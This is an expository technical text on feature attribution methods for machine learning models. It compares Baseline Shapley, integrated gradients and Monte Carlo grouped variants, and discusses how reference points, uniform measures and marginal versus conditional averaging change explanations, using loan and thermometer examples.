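Sundararajan and Najmi's result for models needs completeness, but they leave it off the list of axioms when they state the result. Without completeness, one could double every Baseline Shapley attribution and still satisfy the other five axioms. Elsewhere, they describe completeness as part of framing the problem.

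Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, object that the theory assumes functions that are positive, never fall and have continuous slopes, while neural networks often lack these properties. But the proof handles falling responses by splitting the model in two, and adding a constant can make a response positive without changing any attribution. The assumption of continuous slopes is harder to remove. Many neural networks have kinks in their response, and decision trees have jumps. Baseline Shapley works on these models, but the uniqueness proof does not cover them as it stands.

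### From finite changes to slopes

Borgonovo and colleagues connect Baseline Shapley to sensitivity analysis, where researchers split f(x) − f(r) into finite changes. These are the effects in the anchored decomposition, excluding the constant f(r). Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the changes for all subsets of S add up to f(x_S, r_rest) − f(r), so dividing them up by the Shapley rule gives Baseline Shapley.

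They also define a feature's total effect as its main effect plus all of its interactions. The simplest form of occlusion computes this total effect. For the loan applicant and the reference point (0.4, 0.4), income has a main effect of 32, a Shapley value of 34 and a total effect of 36. For savings, these values are 4, 6 and 8. The Shapley value always lies between the other two if raising features above their reference values never produces a negative finite change. Without this condition, interactions can cancel and the Shapley value can fall outside that range. For example, if a feature's pair interactions sum to 6 and its only three-way interaction is −6, its total effect equals its main effect, but its Shapley value is 1 higher (half of 6 minus a third of 6).

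As the case approaches the reference point, the interactions become negligible. Each feature's Shapley value approaches the model's slope in that feature at the reference point, multiplied by the change in the feature. This approximation is poor over longer distances. At (0.4, 0.4), the loan model has a slope of 60 in income and 20 in savings. Multiplying these by the changes of 0.4 and 0.2 gives 24 and 4, which add up to only 28 of the 40 points.

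### Integrated gradients

One can recover the missing points by averaging the slope over the whole line from the reference point to the case. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method as integrated gradients:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt

The number t gives the position on the line, from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the case. For the loan applicant, the slope in income is 60 + 50t and the slope in savings is 20 + 20t. Their averages along the line are 85 and 30. Multiplying each average by the change in that feature gives 34 for income and 6 for savings, which add up to 40.

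All positions on the line have equal weight, which *GRALIS* describes as Lebesgue measure on the path from 0 to 1. This differs from Lebesgue measure on the input range because the method uses only inputs on the line. In practice, a sum replaces the integral, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps can bring the error within 5%. The method needs slopes, so it does not work for ensembles of decision trees.

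Integrated gradients gave the loan applicant the same attributions as Baseline Shapley because the model has no terms above the second degree, and the two methods always agree on such models. They differ on (x₁ + x₂)³, an example from Sundararajan and Najmi. The response rises from 0 at the reference point (0, 0) to 216 at the case (5, 1). Integrated gradients attributes 180 and 36 to the two features, in the same 5 to 1 ratio as their values, while Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46.

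Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with the same case and reference point. Along the line from (0, 0) to (5, 1), the second number is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it the whole response of 1. For Baseline Shapley, they print attributions of 2.5 and −1.5, but their formula gives ½ to each feature because the response is 0 at both hybrid inputs, (5, 0) and (0, 1).

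This example also shows that integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity. For the case (0.5, 1), the first feature is smaller and gets the whole response of 0.5. Raising that feature to 5 reduces its attribution to 0, although the minimum of two numbers never falls when one of them rises.

Integrated gradients also has uniqueness results. Sundararajan and Najmi derive one by replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the reference point is zero and the model depends only on the sum of those values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds more. Uniqueness is therefore no reason to prefer either method until one has decided which of the two axioms matters more. Sundararajan and Najmi say that neither interpretation of the min example is obviously superior.

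### Small ripples with steep slopes

The representation theorem of Taimeskhanov and Garreau covers Baseline Shapley but not integrated gradients, which a ripple of tiny height can change a great deal. The earlier ripple, 0.01 · sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)), is the case n = 100 of

fₙ(y₁, y₂) = (1/n) · sin(n²(y₁ − y₂))

With the reference point at (0, 0) and the case at (1, 1), the attribution of the first feature is n, although the response fₙ never exceeds 1/n in size. The integral of fₙ against a fixed signed measure is at most 1/n times the total size of the measure, so it shrinks to zero as n grows, while the attribution grows without limit.

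For the same functions, the Baseline Shapley value of the first feature is sin(n²)/n, which is at most 1/n. More generally, a Baseline Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two responses, so changing each of a model's responses by at most ε changes the value by at most 2ε.

Integrated gradients is stable under a stricter condition. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that when a sequence of networks approaches a given network, the attributions also converge if the slopes converge along almost all of the line and stay bounded. The ripples don't meet this condition because their slopes do not stay bounded.

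Integrated gradients also depends on how one measures a feature. For the model x₁x₂, with the reference point at (0, 0) and the case at (1, 1), both methods attribute ½ to each feature. If we record the first feature as its square root, u, the model becomes u²x₂. Every hybrid input still gets the same response, so Baseline Shapley still attributes ½ to each feature. Integrated gradients now attributes ⅔ to the first feature and ⅓ to the second, because a straight line in (u, x₂) is a curve in (x₁, x₂). Scale invariance does not rule this out because it only covers changes of unit and zero point.

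### Moving features in groups

Baseline Shapley is hard to compute for images, where every pixel is a feature. An image of 28 by 28 pixels allows about 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰ orders in which the features can become known. Schut and colleagues therefore developed Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, which combines Baseline Shapley with integrated gradients. "Multi" refers to the features that change together, and the method still uses a single reference point.

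1. Put all n features in some order and divide them into groups of m.
2. Starting from the reference point, move the features in the first group to their values in the case along a straight line, while all other features stay fixed. Compute integrated gradients for this move.
3. Do the same for each further group, leaving the earlier groups at their values in the case.
4. Repeat this for every order and average the attributions.

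Groups of one feature give Baseline Shapley, and a single group of all n features gives integrated gradients. Schut and colleagues prove that for every group size, the method is complete, linear, symmetric and scale-invariant, and satisfies the dummy axiom.

Going through every order is impossible, so the Monte Carlo version (MMBS) samples orders at random. It also estimates each integral from the slope at one random point on the line. For the loan applicant, suppose each group has one feature, income moves first, and the random point is a quarter of the way along. At that point income is 0.5 and savings are 0.4. The slope in income there is 70, so the change of 0.4 gives income 28 points. Savings move next, with income now at 0.8. Their slope is 40 everywhere on this line, so they get 8 points. The sum is 36, which is 4 short of the true difference. A single sample need not be complete,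 but over many samples the averages approach 34 for income and 6 for savings.

Larger groups save a lot of time. On ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs, one sampled order took Schut and colleagues about 696 seconds when they moved each of the roughly 150,000 colour values separately, and 0.23 seconds when they moved them in eight groups. With eight groups, the 1,024 samples they used for their main comparisons would take about four minutes.

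To check the accuracy of MMBS, Schut and colleagues estimated ordinary Baseline Shapley attributions from 10,000 samples on 40 small images of clothing. With eight or more groups, MMBS came very close to these estimates. With one group, MMBS amounts to integrated gradients, and its squared error was more than 1.1 times the squared size of the Baseline Shapley attributions, so giving every pixel zero would have been more accurate. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley thus gave very different attributions even with the same reference point. For larger photographs, the researchers could not compute Baseline Shapley accurately enough to repeat the check, but partial comparisons suggested similar behaviour.

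They also set pixels to zero in order of attribution, highest first, and recorded how the class probability fell. On all three networks, MMBS did better on average by this measure than every existing method they tested. However, the test may favour MMBS over integrated gradients, because a partly deleted image is a hybrid input like those Baseline Shapley uses.

### When a feature equals its reference value

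A feature with the same value in the case and the reference point always gets an attribution of zero. In Baseline Shapley, switching it to its reference value doesn't change the model's output, and in integrated gradients the factor xᵢ − rᵢ is zero. The same is true of every group size in between.

A black reference image causes problems when the image being explained contains a black object. Take a model that detects dark objects on light backgrounds with the formula (1 − p₁)p₂, where p₁ is the brightness of the object, p₂ is the brightness of the background, and brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The output for a black object on a white background is 1. A black reference image assigns an attribution of 0 to the object and 1 to the background, even though the output would have been 0 if the object had been white. A white reference image assigns 1 to the object and 0 to the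 background.

Zero is still the right answer when the question is about the difference between two inputs, because a feature they share cannot explain that difference. The lender who matches the reference point to the applicant's age relies on this. The black image causes trouble because someone who asks why the model detected an object usually doesn't want to know how the picture differs from a black one.

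Another reply is to use more than one reference point. XRAI, a method that finds important regions in images, originally averaged integrated gradients over a black and a white reference image. In the example, this gives the object and the background ½ each. No pixel can match both references, so none automatically gets zero. The explanation also no longer concerns the difference between two images.

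### Inputs that never occur

A common reference point is the mean of the data, which may not describe any possible case. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, note that a feature that is always 0 or 1 can have a mean in between. Using a real person or image as the reference point solves this, but the hybrid inputs can still be impossible. Mase and colleagues give the example of a patient whose systolic blood pressure (normally the higher reading) is below the diastolic. If the case has readings of 150 over 95 and the reference patient 90 over 60, one of the hybrid inputs is 90 over 95. The model will have seen few, if any, such inputs in training, so its responses to them may be unreliable.

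Integrated gradients avoids this particular problem, because if the systolic reading is higher at both ends of the line, it is higher everywhere in between. With a black reference image, the method uses dimmed versions of the photograph, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider more realistic than Baseline Shapley's mixtures of real and black pixels. But for a feature that can only be 0 or 1, the line passes through impossible values such as 0.5, while Baseline Shapley uses only the two real values. The features therefore determine which method produces fewer impossible inputs. Mase and colleagues avoid impossible inputs by using only observed cases, so their method needs data as well as a model.

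### The search for a neutral point

In cost sharing, zero is a natural reference point because users who demand nothing cause no costs. Few models have such an input. One can look for a reference point where the response is close to zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the attributions then divide up the response itself. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* mentions the black image as a rule of thumb but calls the choice of reference point an open research question.

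Schut and colleagues explain that no image can be fully neutral for a classifier, because the class probabilities sum to one and so cannot all be zero. With a thousand classes, nearly all can be close to zero, but with two classes at least one has a probability of ½ or more. Even reference images with a response of zero can produce different explanations. The model for dark objects responds with 0 to both the black and the white image, yet the explanations against them are opposites. Schut and colleagues also found that five reference images produced different explanations for a photograph of a toucan, although the network gave each of the five no more than a 0.5% probability of being a toucan.

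The meaning of "zero" also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Programmers often rescale a network's inputs so that their mean over the training data is zero. An input of all zeros is then close to the average colour, and a black image consists of negative numbers.

A neutral point is unnecessary if the question already implies a reference. Someone who wants to know why a score has changed since last year can use last year's input, and a declined applicant can ask for a comparison with a particular successful applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this flexibility as an advantage, but acknowledge that choosing a reference point and interpreting the result takes extra effort, and that sometimes there is no compelling choice.

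Random Baseline Shapley averages Baseline Shapley over reference points drawn from a distribution. Expected Gradients does the same for integrated gradients, with reference points from the training data. Averaging preserves linearity, demand monotonicity and zero attribution for ignored features, because these properties hold for each reference point. Symmetry holds only if the distribution also treats the interchangeable features alike. If two features play the same role in a model but one has a higher mean in the data, they can get unequal attributions for an applicant with equal values of both.

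## What does an explanation averaged uniformly over the input range say?

Someone who has no compelling reference point can average over many. The simplest way is to weight every point in a declared range equally, which means using the Lebesgue measure scaled to total 1. The explanation then compares the model's response for the case with its average response over the range. The loan applicant's score is 56 and the average is 29.17. The Shapley values split the difference of 26.83 into 23.58 for income and 3.25 for savings.

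None of these figures depends on who has applied for a loan. If the lender deletes the richest of the four earlier applicants from the background sample, the sample's average score falls from 23.5 to 5.83, and the explanations computed against it change too. The average over the unit square stays at 29.17 until someone changes the model or the range. Two people who use the same model and range will get the same explanation without sharing any data.

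Uniform averaging suits simulators, programs that calculate how a physical system behaves, because there is often no population of cases that supplies their inputs. Francom, Sansó and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Emulation for Functional Data using Bayesian Adaptive Splines*, call assessing a simulator's sensitivity to its inputs a fundamental task. When the simulator is slow, researchers often do this with an emulator, a faster statistical model that imitates it. Francom and colleagues want an emulator to be accurate over wide ranges of input values.

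A uniform average also suits designed experiments. If a baker tries every combination of five evenly spaced oven temperatures and five evenly spaced baking times, the data fill the range evenly, so a uniform average describes both the experiment and the function. It can also suit a developer who wants to check a model before anyone has used it, since the developer may have a specification of the permitted inputs but no record of actual ones.

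### Partial dependence over the range

Under the uniform measure, the loan model's partial dependence functions, which give the average response at each value of one feature, are

PD₁(x₁) = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, z) dz = 50x₁² + 25x₁

PD₂(x₂) = ∫₀¹ f(z, x₂) dz = 16.67 + 25x₂

The first curve rises from 0 to 75 as income goes from 0 to 1, and the second rises from 16.67 to 41.67 as savings go from 0 to 1. At the applicant's values, the curves equal 52 and 31.67, which are the entries of the value function when only one feature is known.

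With the background sample, the curve for income is 50x₁² + 20x₁, because the sample's average savings are 0.4 rather than 0.5, the midpoint of the range. Removing the richest applicant lowers average savings to about 0.27 and changes the curve to 50x₁² + 13.3x₁. A lender who compares such curves from one year to the next can't tell from the curves alone whether the model or the applicants changed. With a uniform measure over a fixed range, only a change in the model can change the curves.

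### Sobol' indices

A partial dependence curve shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect. Sobol' indices compare features by a single number each, their share of the variance in the response. If the features are independent, the index of feature i is

Sᵢ = Var( E[f(X) | Xᵢ] ) / Var( f(X) )

Here E[f(X) | Xᵢ] is the average response when only feature i is known. For independent uniform features, it is the partial dependence function above, so the numerator is the variance of that function. The index is also the share of the output variance that learning the value of feature i would remove on average. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2018) therefore recommends the index for deciding which input's uncertainty to reduce first.

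This index leaves out interactions. The total index includes them:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var( E[f(X) | all features except Xᵢ] ) / Var( f(X) )

The total index of feature i is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we learned every feature except i. For the loan model on the unit square, the variance of the score is 552.1. It splits into 482.6 for income, 52.1 for savings and 17.4 for the interaction, since variances add up under this measure. The Sobol' indices are therefore 87% for income and 9% for savings, and the total indices are 91% and 13%. Both total indices include the interaction, so they sum to 103% before rounding. In a model without interactions they would sum to 100%.

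Borgonovo and colleagues report that one standard sampling design needs N(d + 2) model runs to estimate all the Sobol' and total indices of d features, where N is the basic sample size. With ten features and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs, which is one reason to build an emulator when a simulator takes an hour per run.

### The range is part of the answer

Suppose the lender serves only people who earn between 40,000 and 60,000 dollars, and so declares a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for income while leaving savings between 0 and 1. The formula for the score stays the same, but the Sobol' index of income falls from 87% to 26% and that of savings rises from 9% to 73%. Income still has a steep effect on the score, but it can't produce much variation over such a narrow range. A statement that income is the most important feature is therefore incomplete unless it gives the range.

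The direction of a main effect can be less fragile. Borgonovo and colleagues show that if a response never falls as a feature rises, the feature's main effect has the same direction under any of the measures they consider. The loan score never falls as income or savings rise, so both partial dependence curves slope upwards on every range of non-negative values. This guarantee does not extend to the ranking of features or the size of interactions.

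Researchers who study simulators face this problem too. They don't have to ask who is in the dataset, but they still have to choose and defend a distribution for the inputs, and they often disagree about it. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a count of nineteen different distributions that researchers assigned to climate sensitivity (the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide) within ten years. They also cite a test by Paleari and Confalonieri on a simulation model called WARM, in which uncertainty about the input distributions changed which variables were most important in 22% of cases.

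A common way to set the range is to use the smallest and largest values in the data. *Functional Decomposition*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the ANOVA decomposition with this range. Setting the range this way makes the uniform average much less independent of the dataset. One applicant with an income ten times the previous maximum would stretch the range roughly tenfold and put about nine tenths of the weight on incomes that no one else has. In a background sample of a thousand, the same applicant would have a weight of one in a thousand. An engineer who takes the range from the operating limits of a machine avoids this problem.

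### Equal weight on which scale?

Take a model with one feature, f(x) = log₁₀(x), where x runs from 1 to 100. If every value of x has equal weight, the average response is

(1/99) ∫₁¹⁰⁰ log₁₀(x) dx ≈ 1.59

If the feature is instead recorded as its logarithm, u = log₁₀(x), which runs from 0 to 2, the model becomes f(u) = u. The average response is 1 when every value of u has equal weight. The input x = 10 also has a response of 1, so it is exactly average on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.59 below average on the raw scale.

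The two averages differ because intervals of equal length on one scale have unequal lengths on the other. The values from 10 to 100 make up 91% of the raw range and half of the logarithmic one. Extending the range to 1,000 raises the averages to 2.57 and 1.5, so the input x = 10 is now below both averages, by 1.57 on the raw scale and 0.5 on the logarithmic scale.

A uniform measure stays uniform when converting the units takes only a multiplication and perhaps a shift, as with dollars and cents or Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the conversion stretches all parts of the range equally. The end points must be converted too. But many everyday units are not related in this way. Americans rate cars in miles per gallon, and Europeans usually rate them by the fuel needed for a fixed distance. For cars that do between 20 and 60 miles per gallon, the middle of the range is 40. The same cars use between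 5 and 1.67 gallons per 100 miles, and the middle of that range is 3.33 gallons, which is 30 miles per gallon.

A Dirac measure stays the same when the unit changes. A reference car that does 30 miles per gallon is the same car when its fuel use is given as 3.33 gallons per 100 miles, and the model returns the same response once its formula has been converted. The same holds for a background sample, which is a set of cars with a weight on each. A rule for picking the reference point can still depend on the unit. The mean of two cars that do 20 and 60 miles per gallon is 40 miles per gallon, but averaging their gallons per 100 miles gives the equivalent of 30. The uniform measure weights each interval by its length on the scale, so converting from miles per gallon to gallons per 100 miles changes the weights.

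Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe partial dependence under the uniform distribution as assuming "no prior over the input space", but this is true only relative to a scale. If x ranges from 1 to 100, a uniform distribution over x puts about 90% of inputs above 10, while a uniform distribution over log₁₀(x) puts half there. On the percentile scale that Goda uses, the uniform measure corresponds to each feature's own data distribution.

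For some features, the subject matter determines the scale. Chemists measure acidity as pH, which is already logarithmic, so it is natural to spread values evenly in pH. Otherwise, one can compute the explanation on each plausible scale and report all the results. Borgonovo and colleagues also study mixing the candidate distributions, with a probability assigned to each. The variance of the response is then the average of the variances under the candidates plus a term for the differences between their means. If the raw and logarithmic scales for x from 1 to 100 each get a probability of one half, the variance is about 0.33, and about a quarter of it is due solely to uncertainty about which scale to use.

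### The weight of regions without data

With many features, most of the input range can contain no data. Suppose the data fill half of each feature's range. With one feature, half of the uniform weight falls where there are data. With two, at most a quarter does, and with ten, at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If a ten-feature model's responses average 50 where there are data and 80 elsewhere, the uniform average is at least 79.97.

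Data that cover the full range of every feature can still leave most of the volume empty. If two features between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 0.1, the data occupy a band along the diagonal with 19% of the area. With five such pairs, or ten features, the data occupy 0.19⁵ of the volume, about 0.025%.

Collecting more data does little to fill a high-dimensional space. Manzhos, in *Efficient Machine Learning from Sparse Data in High-D Feature Spaces*, calculates that a million points in 20 dimensions amount to about two points per dimension, since a grid with two values for each of 20 features has about a million points. Ten million points raise this to 2.2.

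In *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (2007), Giles Hooker objects that common diagnostics can overemphasise a function's behaviour in regions of very low probability. Training fits a model to the data. Where there are no data, the model's output depends on how it extrapolates. A linear model continues its line, and a decision tree repeats the value of its outermost box. An effect averaged over such regions may mainly reflect this extrapolation.

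Averaging uniformly can produce misleading explanations. Suppose that no applicant has ever combined an income above 0.5 with savings below 0.5. One model gives everyone a score of 50. A second model gives 90 in that empty quarter of the square and 50 everywhere else. No test on the lender's files can distinguish the two. Under the uniform measure, the inputs have no effect in the first model. The second model averages 60, and an applicant with high income and high savings gets Shapley values of 5 for income and −15 for savings. The lender would tell this applicant that high savings lowered the score by 15 points, although everyone in the files scores 50.

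To fix this, Hooker weights the decomposition by a density, so that the effects have to fit the model closely where the density is high and hardly at all where it is near zero. The uniform measure is the special case where the density is constant. *Functional Decomposition* calls the joint distribution of the data the natural choice, and *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) adds that a product of separate densities, one for each feature, does not solve the problem. A product can't represent the empty corner in the loan example, where every income and every level of savings occurs but one combination does not.

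The remedy requires estimating the joint density, which is hard when there are many features, and solving for all the effects together instead of one at a time. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives explicit formulas for dependent features, but only where the density stays above some positive minimum, which rules out empty regions. A cruder option from *Functional Decomposition* is to start with the uniform measure and cut out the areas without data. In the example, both models score 50 everywhere in the remaining area, so neither has any effects.

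### When the empty regions matter

Leaving the empty quarter out of the average also hides the second model's score of 90 there. If the lender opens a branch in a city where many young people earn well and have saved little, the model will give all of them this score, which nobody at the lender has seen before. An average weighted by past applicants can't reveal this, because it gives applicants like these no weight. The uniform average of 60 shows before the branch opens that scores somewhere in the permitted range differ from those in the files. Someone who asks how a model behaves outside its training data is asking about these responses, so they belong in the explanation.

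However, a fault that adds 40 points in 1% of the volume moves the uniform average by only 0.4, so a tester should also look at individual responses across the range. The average does not show whether a response is right, either. The model returns 90 in the empty quarter, but the files contain no loans that would confirm or refute it. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) addresses this separate problem by bounding the values a function can take outside the region with data, using the function's derivatives inside that region and the distance from it.

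The objection is weaker for a simulator. Its equations come from physics rather than from a fit to past cases, so an untried input is not an extrapolation in Hooker's sense, as long as the equations hold there. An emulator does learn from examples, but researchers can spread its training runs over the whole range.

### Words and categories

If a feature's values are words or categories, a uniform average gives each of the k values a weight of 1/k, because length, area and volume have no meaning for them. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, each answer gets a weight of one half, even if the disease affects one person in ten thousand.

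If every category gets equal weight, the average depends on how the categories are defined, much as the uniform measure depends on the scale. Suppose a model scores employed applicants 60, self-employed ones 50 and unemployed ones 10. The average over the three categories is 40. If the lender splits "employed" into full-time and part-time, and the model scores both 60, the average over the four categories is 45. No applicant's score has changed, but an unemployed applicant is now 35 points below average instead of 30.

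The problem of empty regions is extreme when text inputs are weighted equally. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, and hardly any of them are sentences. A uniform average over them would consist almost entirely of the model's responses to gibberish.

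## What changes when the data supply the measure?

A measure taken from the data gives no weight to values that never occur. But when features depend on each other, the data can supply more than one measure. Suppose a lender knows an applicant's income and treats age and savings as unknown. It can draw the age and the savings separately, each from all the applicants in its files. It can take both from the same earlier applicant, which keeps real pairs together. Or it can take both from an earlier applicant with the same income, so that they also fit the known income.

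Each procedure has its own value function. Let X be a random row of the data, and Pⱼ the distribution of feature j alone.

Product of single-feature distributions: v(S) = ∫ f(x_S, z_rest) ∏ dPⱼ(zⱼ)

Joint distribution, regardless of the known features: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Distribution given the known features: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The product and joint versions are both forms of marginal averaging, because neither takes the known values into account. They agree if the unknown features are independent of one another, if only one feature is unknown, or if the model is a sum of single-feature functions. The joint version agrees with conditional averaging if the unknown features are independent of the known ones. If all the features are independent, all three versions agree.

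Two perfect thermometers in the same room are an extreme case of dependence. Their readings x₁ and x₂ are always equal and, on a suitable scale, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The model f = x₁ does not use the second reading. Both thermometers now read 1, so the model's output is 1.

| Reference measure | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirac at (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
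| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

Marginal and conditional averaging differ only in v(2), the average response when only the second reading is known. Marginal averaging pairs a second reading of 1 with first readings from the whole range, so the average stays at 1/2. Under conditional averaging, a second reading of 1 implies a first reading of 1, so the average rises to 1 and the second thermometer gets half the credit, although the model never uses it.

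The product and joint versions give the same figures here because the model is linear. For the model x₁x₂, they would differ when neither reading is known, since the average output is 1/4 over independent draws and 1/3 over whole rows. From here on, marginal averaging means the joint version, which a background sample of whole rows approximates.

### Where common methods fit

In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) sort explanation methods by measure and attribution rule. They define three decompositions, which differ in their measure. The baseline decomposition is the anchored one, with a Dirac measure, while the marginal and conditional decompositions use the joint and conditional value functions above. The attribution rule determines how much of the interactions each feature receives.

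| Attribution rule | Dirac measure | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include alone | ArchAttribute (for groups of features) | Partial dependence plot | M-plot |
| Shapley value | Baseline Shapley | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
| Remove from full input | Occlusion | Permutation feature importance | Conditional feature importance |

An M-plot shows the average response among cases that share a given value of the feature. For the second thermometer, the partial dependence plot is a flat line at 1/2, and the M-plot is a straight line from 0 to 1. The two importance measures in the bottom row show how much a model's accuracy over the whole dataset falls when one feature becomes unknown. SAGE, a Shapley method for accuracy, belongs in two columns because its definition uses conditional averaging but its software uses marginal averaging.

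Fumagalli and colleagues also prove when the columns agree. For a linear model, a reference point at the mean gives the same result as marginal averaging even if the features are dependent, and the reference point (1/2, 1/2) gives the thermometers 1/2 and 0. For other models that are linear in each feature separately, their proof also assumes that the features are independent, in which case all three columns agree.

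When features are dependent, the choice of attribution rule matters much more under conditional averaging. In the thermometer example, each thermometer has a main effect of 1/2, and the interaction is −1/2 because the second reading adds nothing once the first is known. A rule that measures the effect of including one thermometer alone therefore gives each 1/2, while a rule that measures the effect of removing one from the full input gives each 0.

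Fumagalli and colleagues observed the same pattern with four normally distributed features and the model 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which ignores the fourth. They explained its output for an input where every feature equals 1. With a correlation of 0.9 between all pairs, conditional averaging gave all four features similarly high effects when each was included alone. The formula gives 6.5 for each feature the model uses and 6.37 for the ignored one. Removing x₁ from the full input changes the conditional average by only 0.14, because the other three features nearly determine its value. Under marginal averaging, the same removal changes the average by 4.

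### The case for intervening on the inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal averaging is the right choice in principle. SHAP's inventors, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, had defined it with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. This encouraged other researchers to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider that effort a mistake because they think SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages.

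Their argument separates a feature of the world from the number that someone enters into a program. The two thermometers agree because the same room temperature causes both readings. But a technician can type 1 into the model's first input field without changing the second field. This is an intervention, and causal theory distinguishes it from observing that the first reading happens to be 1. Observing it tells us about the second reading, while typing it in does not. If we intervene on the inputs in S and leave the others to vary as they normally do, the average response is

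E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

where Y is the program's output and "do" marks an intervention. The right-hand side is the joint version of marginal averaging. The product version does not follow from this argument, because an intervention on some inputs leaves the dependence among the others intact.

The argument's only causal claim is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program. Whether income causes savings, or age causes both, does not affect what the program does with the numbers.

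Many later researchers accepted this. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that marginal averaging dominates recent work, that SHAP's creators have adopted it for its causal interpretation, and that the most common software packages use it. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Someone who runs a common package with its default settings is probably using marginal averaging.

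### The case against impossible inputs

Marginal averaging evaluates the model on hybrid inputs, and when features are dependent, many of these are impossible. The real thermometer readings lie on the diagonal of the unit square, but the hybrid inputs for v(2) include pairs such as (0.3, 1). Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give examples of such inputs from ordinary data: people who finished high school before they were born, residents of both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose lowest oxygen saturation is above their average. When they shuffled one of two columns in Boston housing data, they got districts that combined high crime with many large building lots, unlike any in the real data.

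Hooker's objection to uniform averages, that they rely on extrapolation, thus applies to marginal averages too. Mase and colleagues argue that users can't trust an explanation that depends on a model's responses to inputs unlike the data. They also cite work by Slack and others showing that these responses can be manipulated. A model can be unfair on real data and still appear fair in SHAP and LIME explanations, because both methods also query it on artificial inputs, where it can behave differently.

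Janzing assumes that we are explaining a program, which returns a number for any pair of readings. Whitehouse and colleagues want to explain the outcome itself, using the average outcome among cases with given feature values. That average does not exist for a combination that never occurs, so they have to assume that hybrid inputs and real rows cover the same combinations. They note that this assumption generally fails if the two have different supports. It fails in the thermometer example, where the program returns a number for (0.3, 1) but no average outcome exists because two perfect thermometers never disagree.

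### Testing the two replies

The standard objection to conditional averaging is that it gives credit to features the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi had already pointed this out, and Janzing and colleagues give a binary version of the thermometer example in which the unused feature gets 1/4 or −1/4. They explain that this only appears to violate Shapley's axiom that a participant who adds nothing gets nothing, because the axiom applies to the value function v and not to the model f. Under conditional averaging, v changes when the second reading becomes known, even though f does not use that reading.

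Crediting a feature the model ignores can mislead people. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an auditor checking that a model doesn't use a forbidden feature. If the feature gets a sizeable attribution, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. Mase and colleagues agree that telling a loan applicant to change a feature the model ignores would be bad advice. But they still want a method that can credit ignored features, because one that always gives them zero can't detect when a model without access to race treats racial groups differently through features associated with race.

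Conditional averaging also splits credit among duplicates. With ten identical thermometers, each gets 1/20, whichever one the model uses. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that two strongly related features can share their importance until both look unimportant. They also pass on a warning that a protected feature can look less important than it is if the calculation includes a close substitute. Under marginal averaging, the one thermometer the model uses keeps its 1/2 however many copies there are.

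The objection to marginal averaging is that its answers can depend on a model's arbitrary behaviour away from the data. Here are four models that return the correct temperature whenever the two thermometers agree.

| Model | Marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) | Conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
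| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

No test on real readings can distinguish these models, and the training data don't favor any of them. The training method or chance may determine which one a developer gets. Under marginal averaging, a high second reading can therefore count for the prediction, against it, or not at all, depending on a difference between the models that never affects a real prediction.

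Someone who favours marginal averaging can answer that the four models really are different. If the first thermometer breaks and reads 0 while the room is at 1, the first model returns 0, the second returns 1, and the last returns −10. An engineer would want to know this before installing the model. Conditional averaging cannot reveal the difference, because it gives all four models the same attributions.

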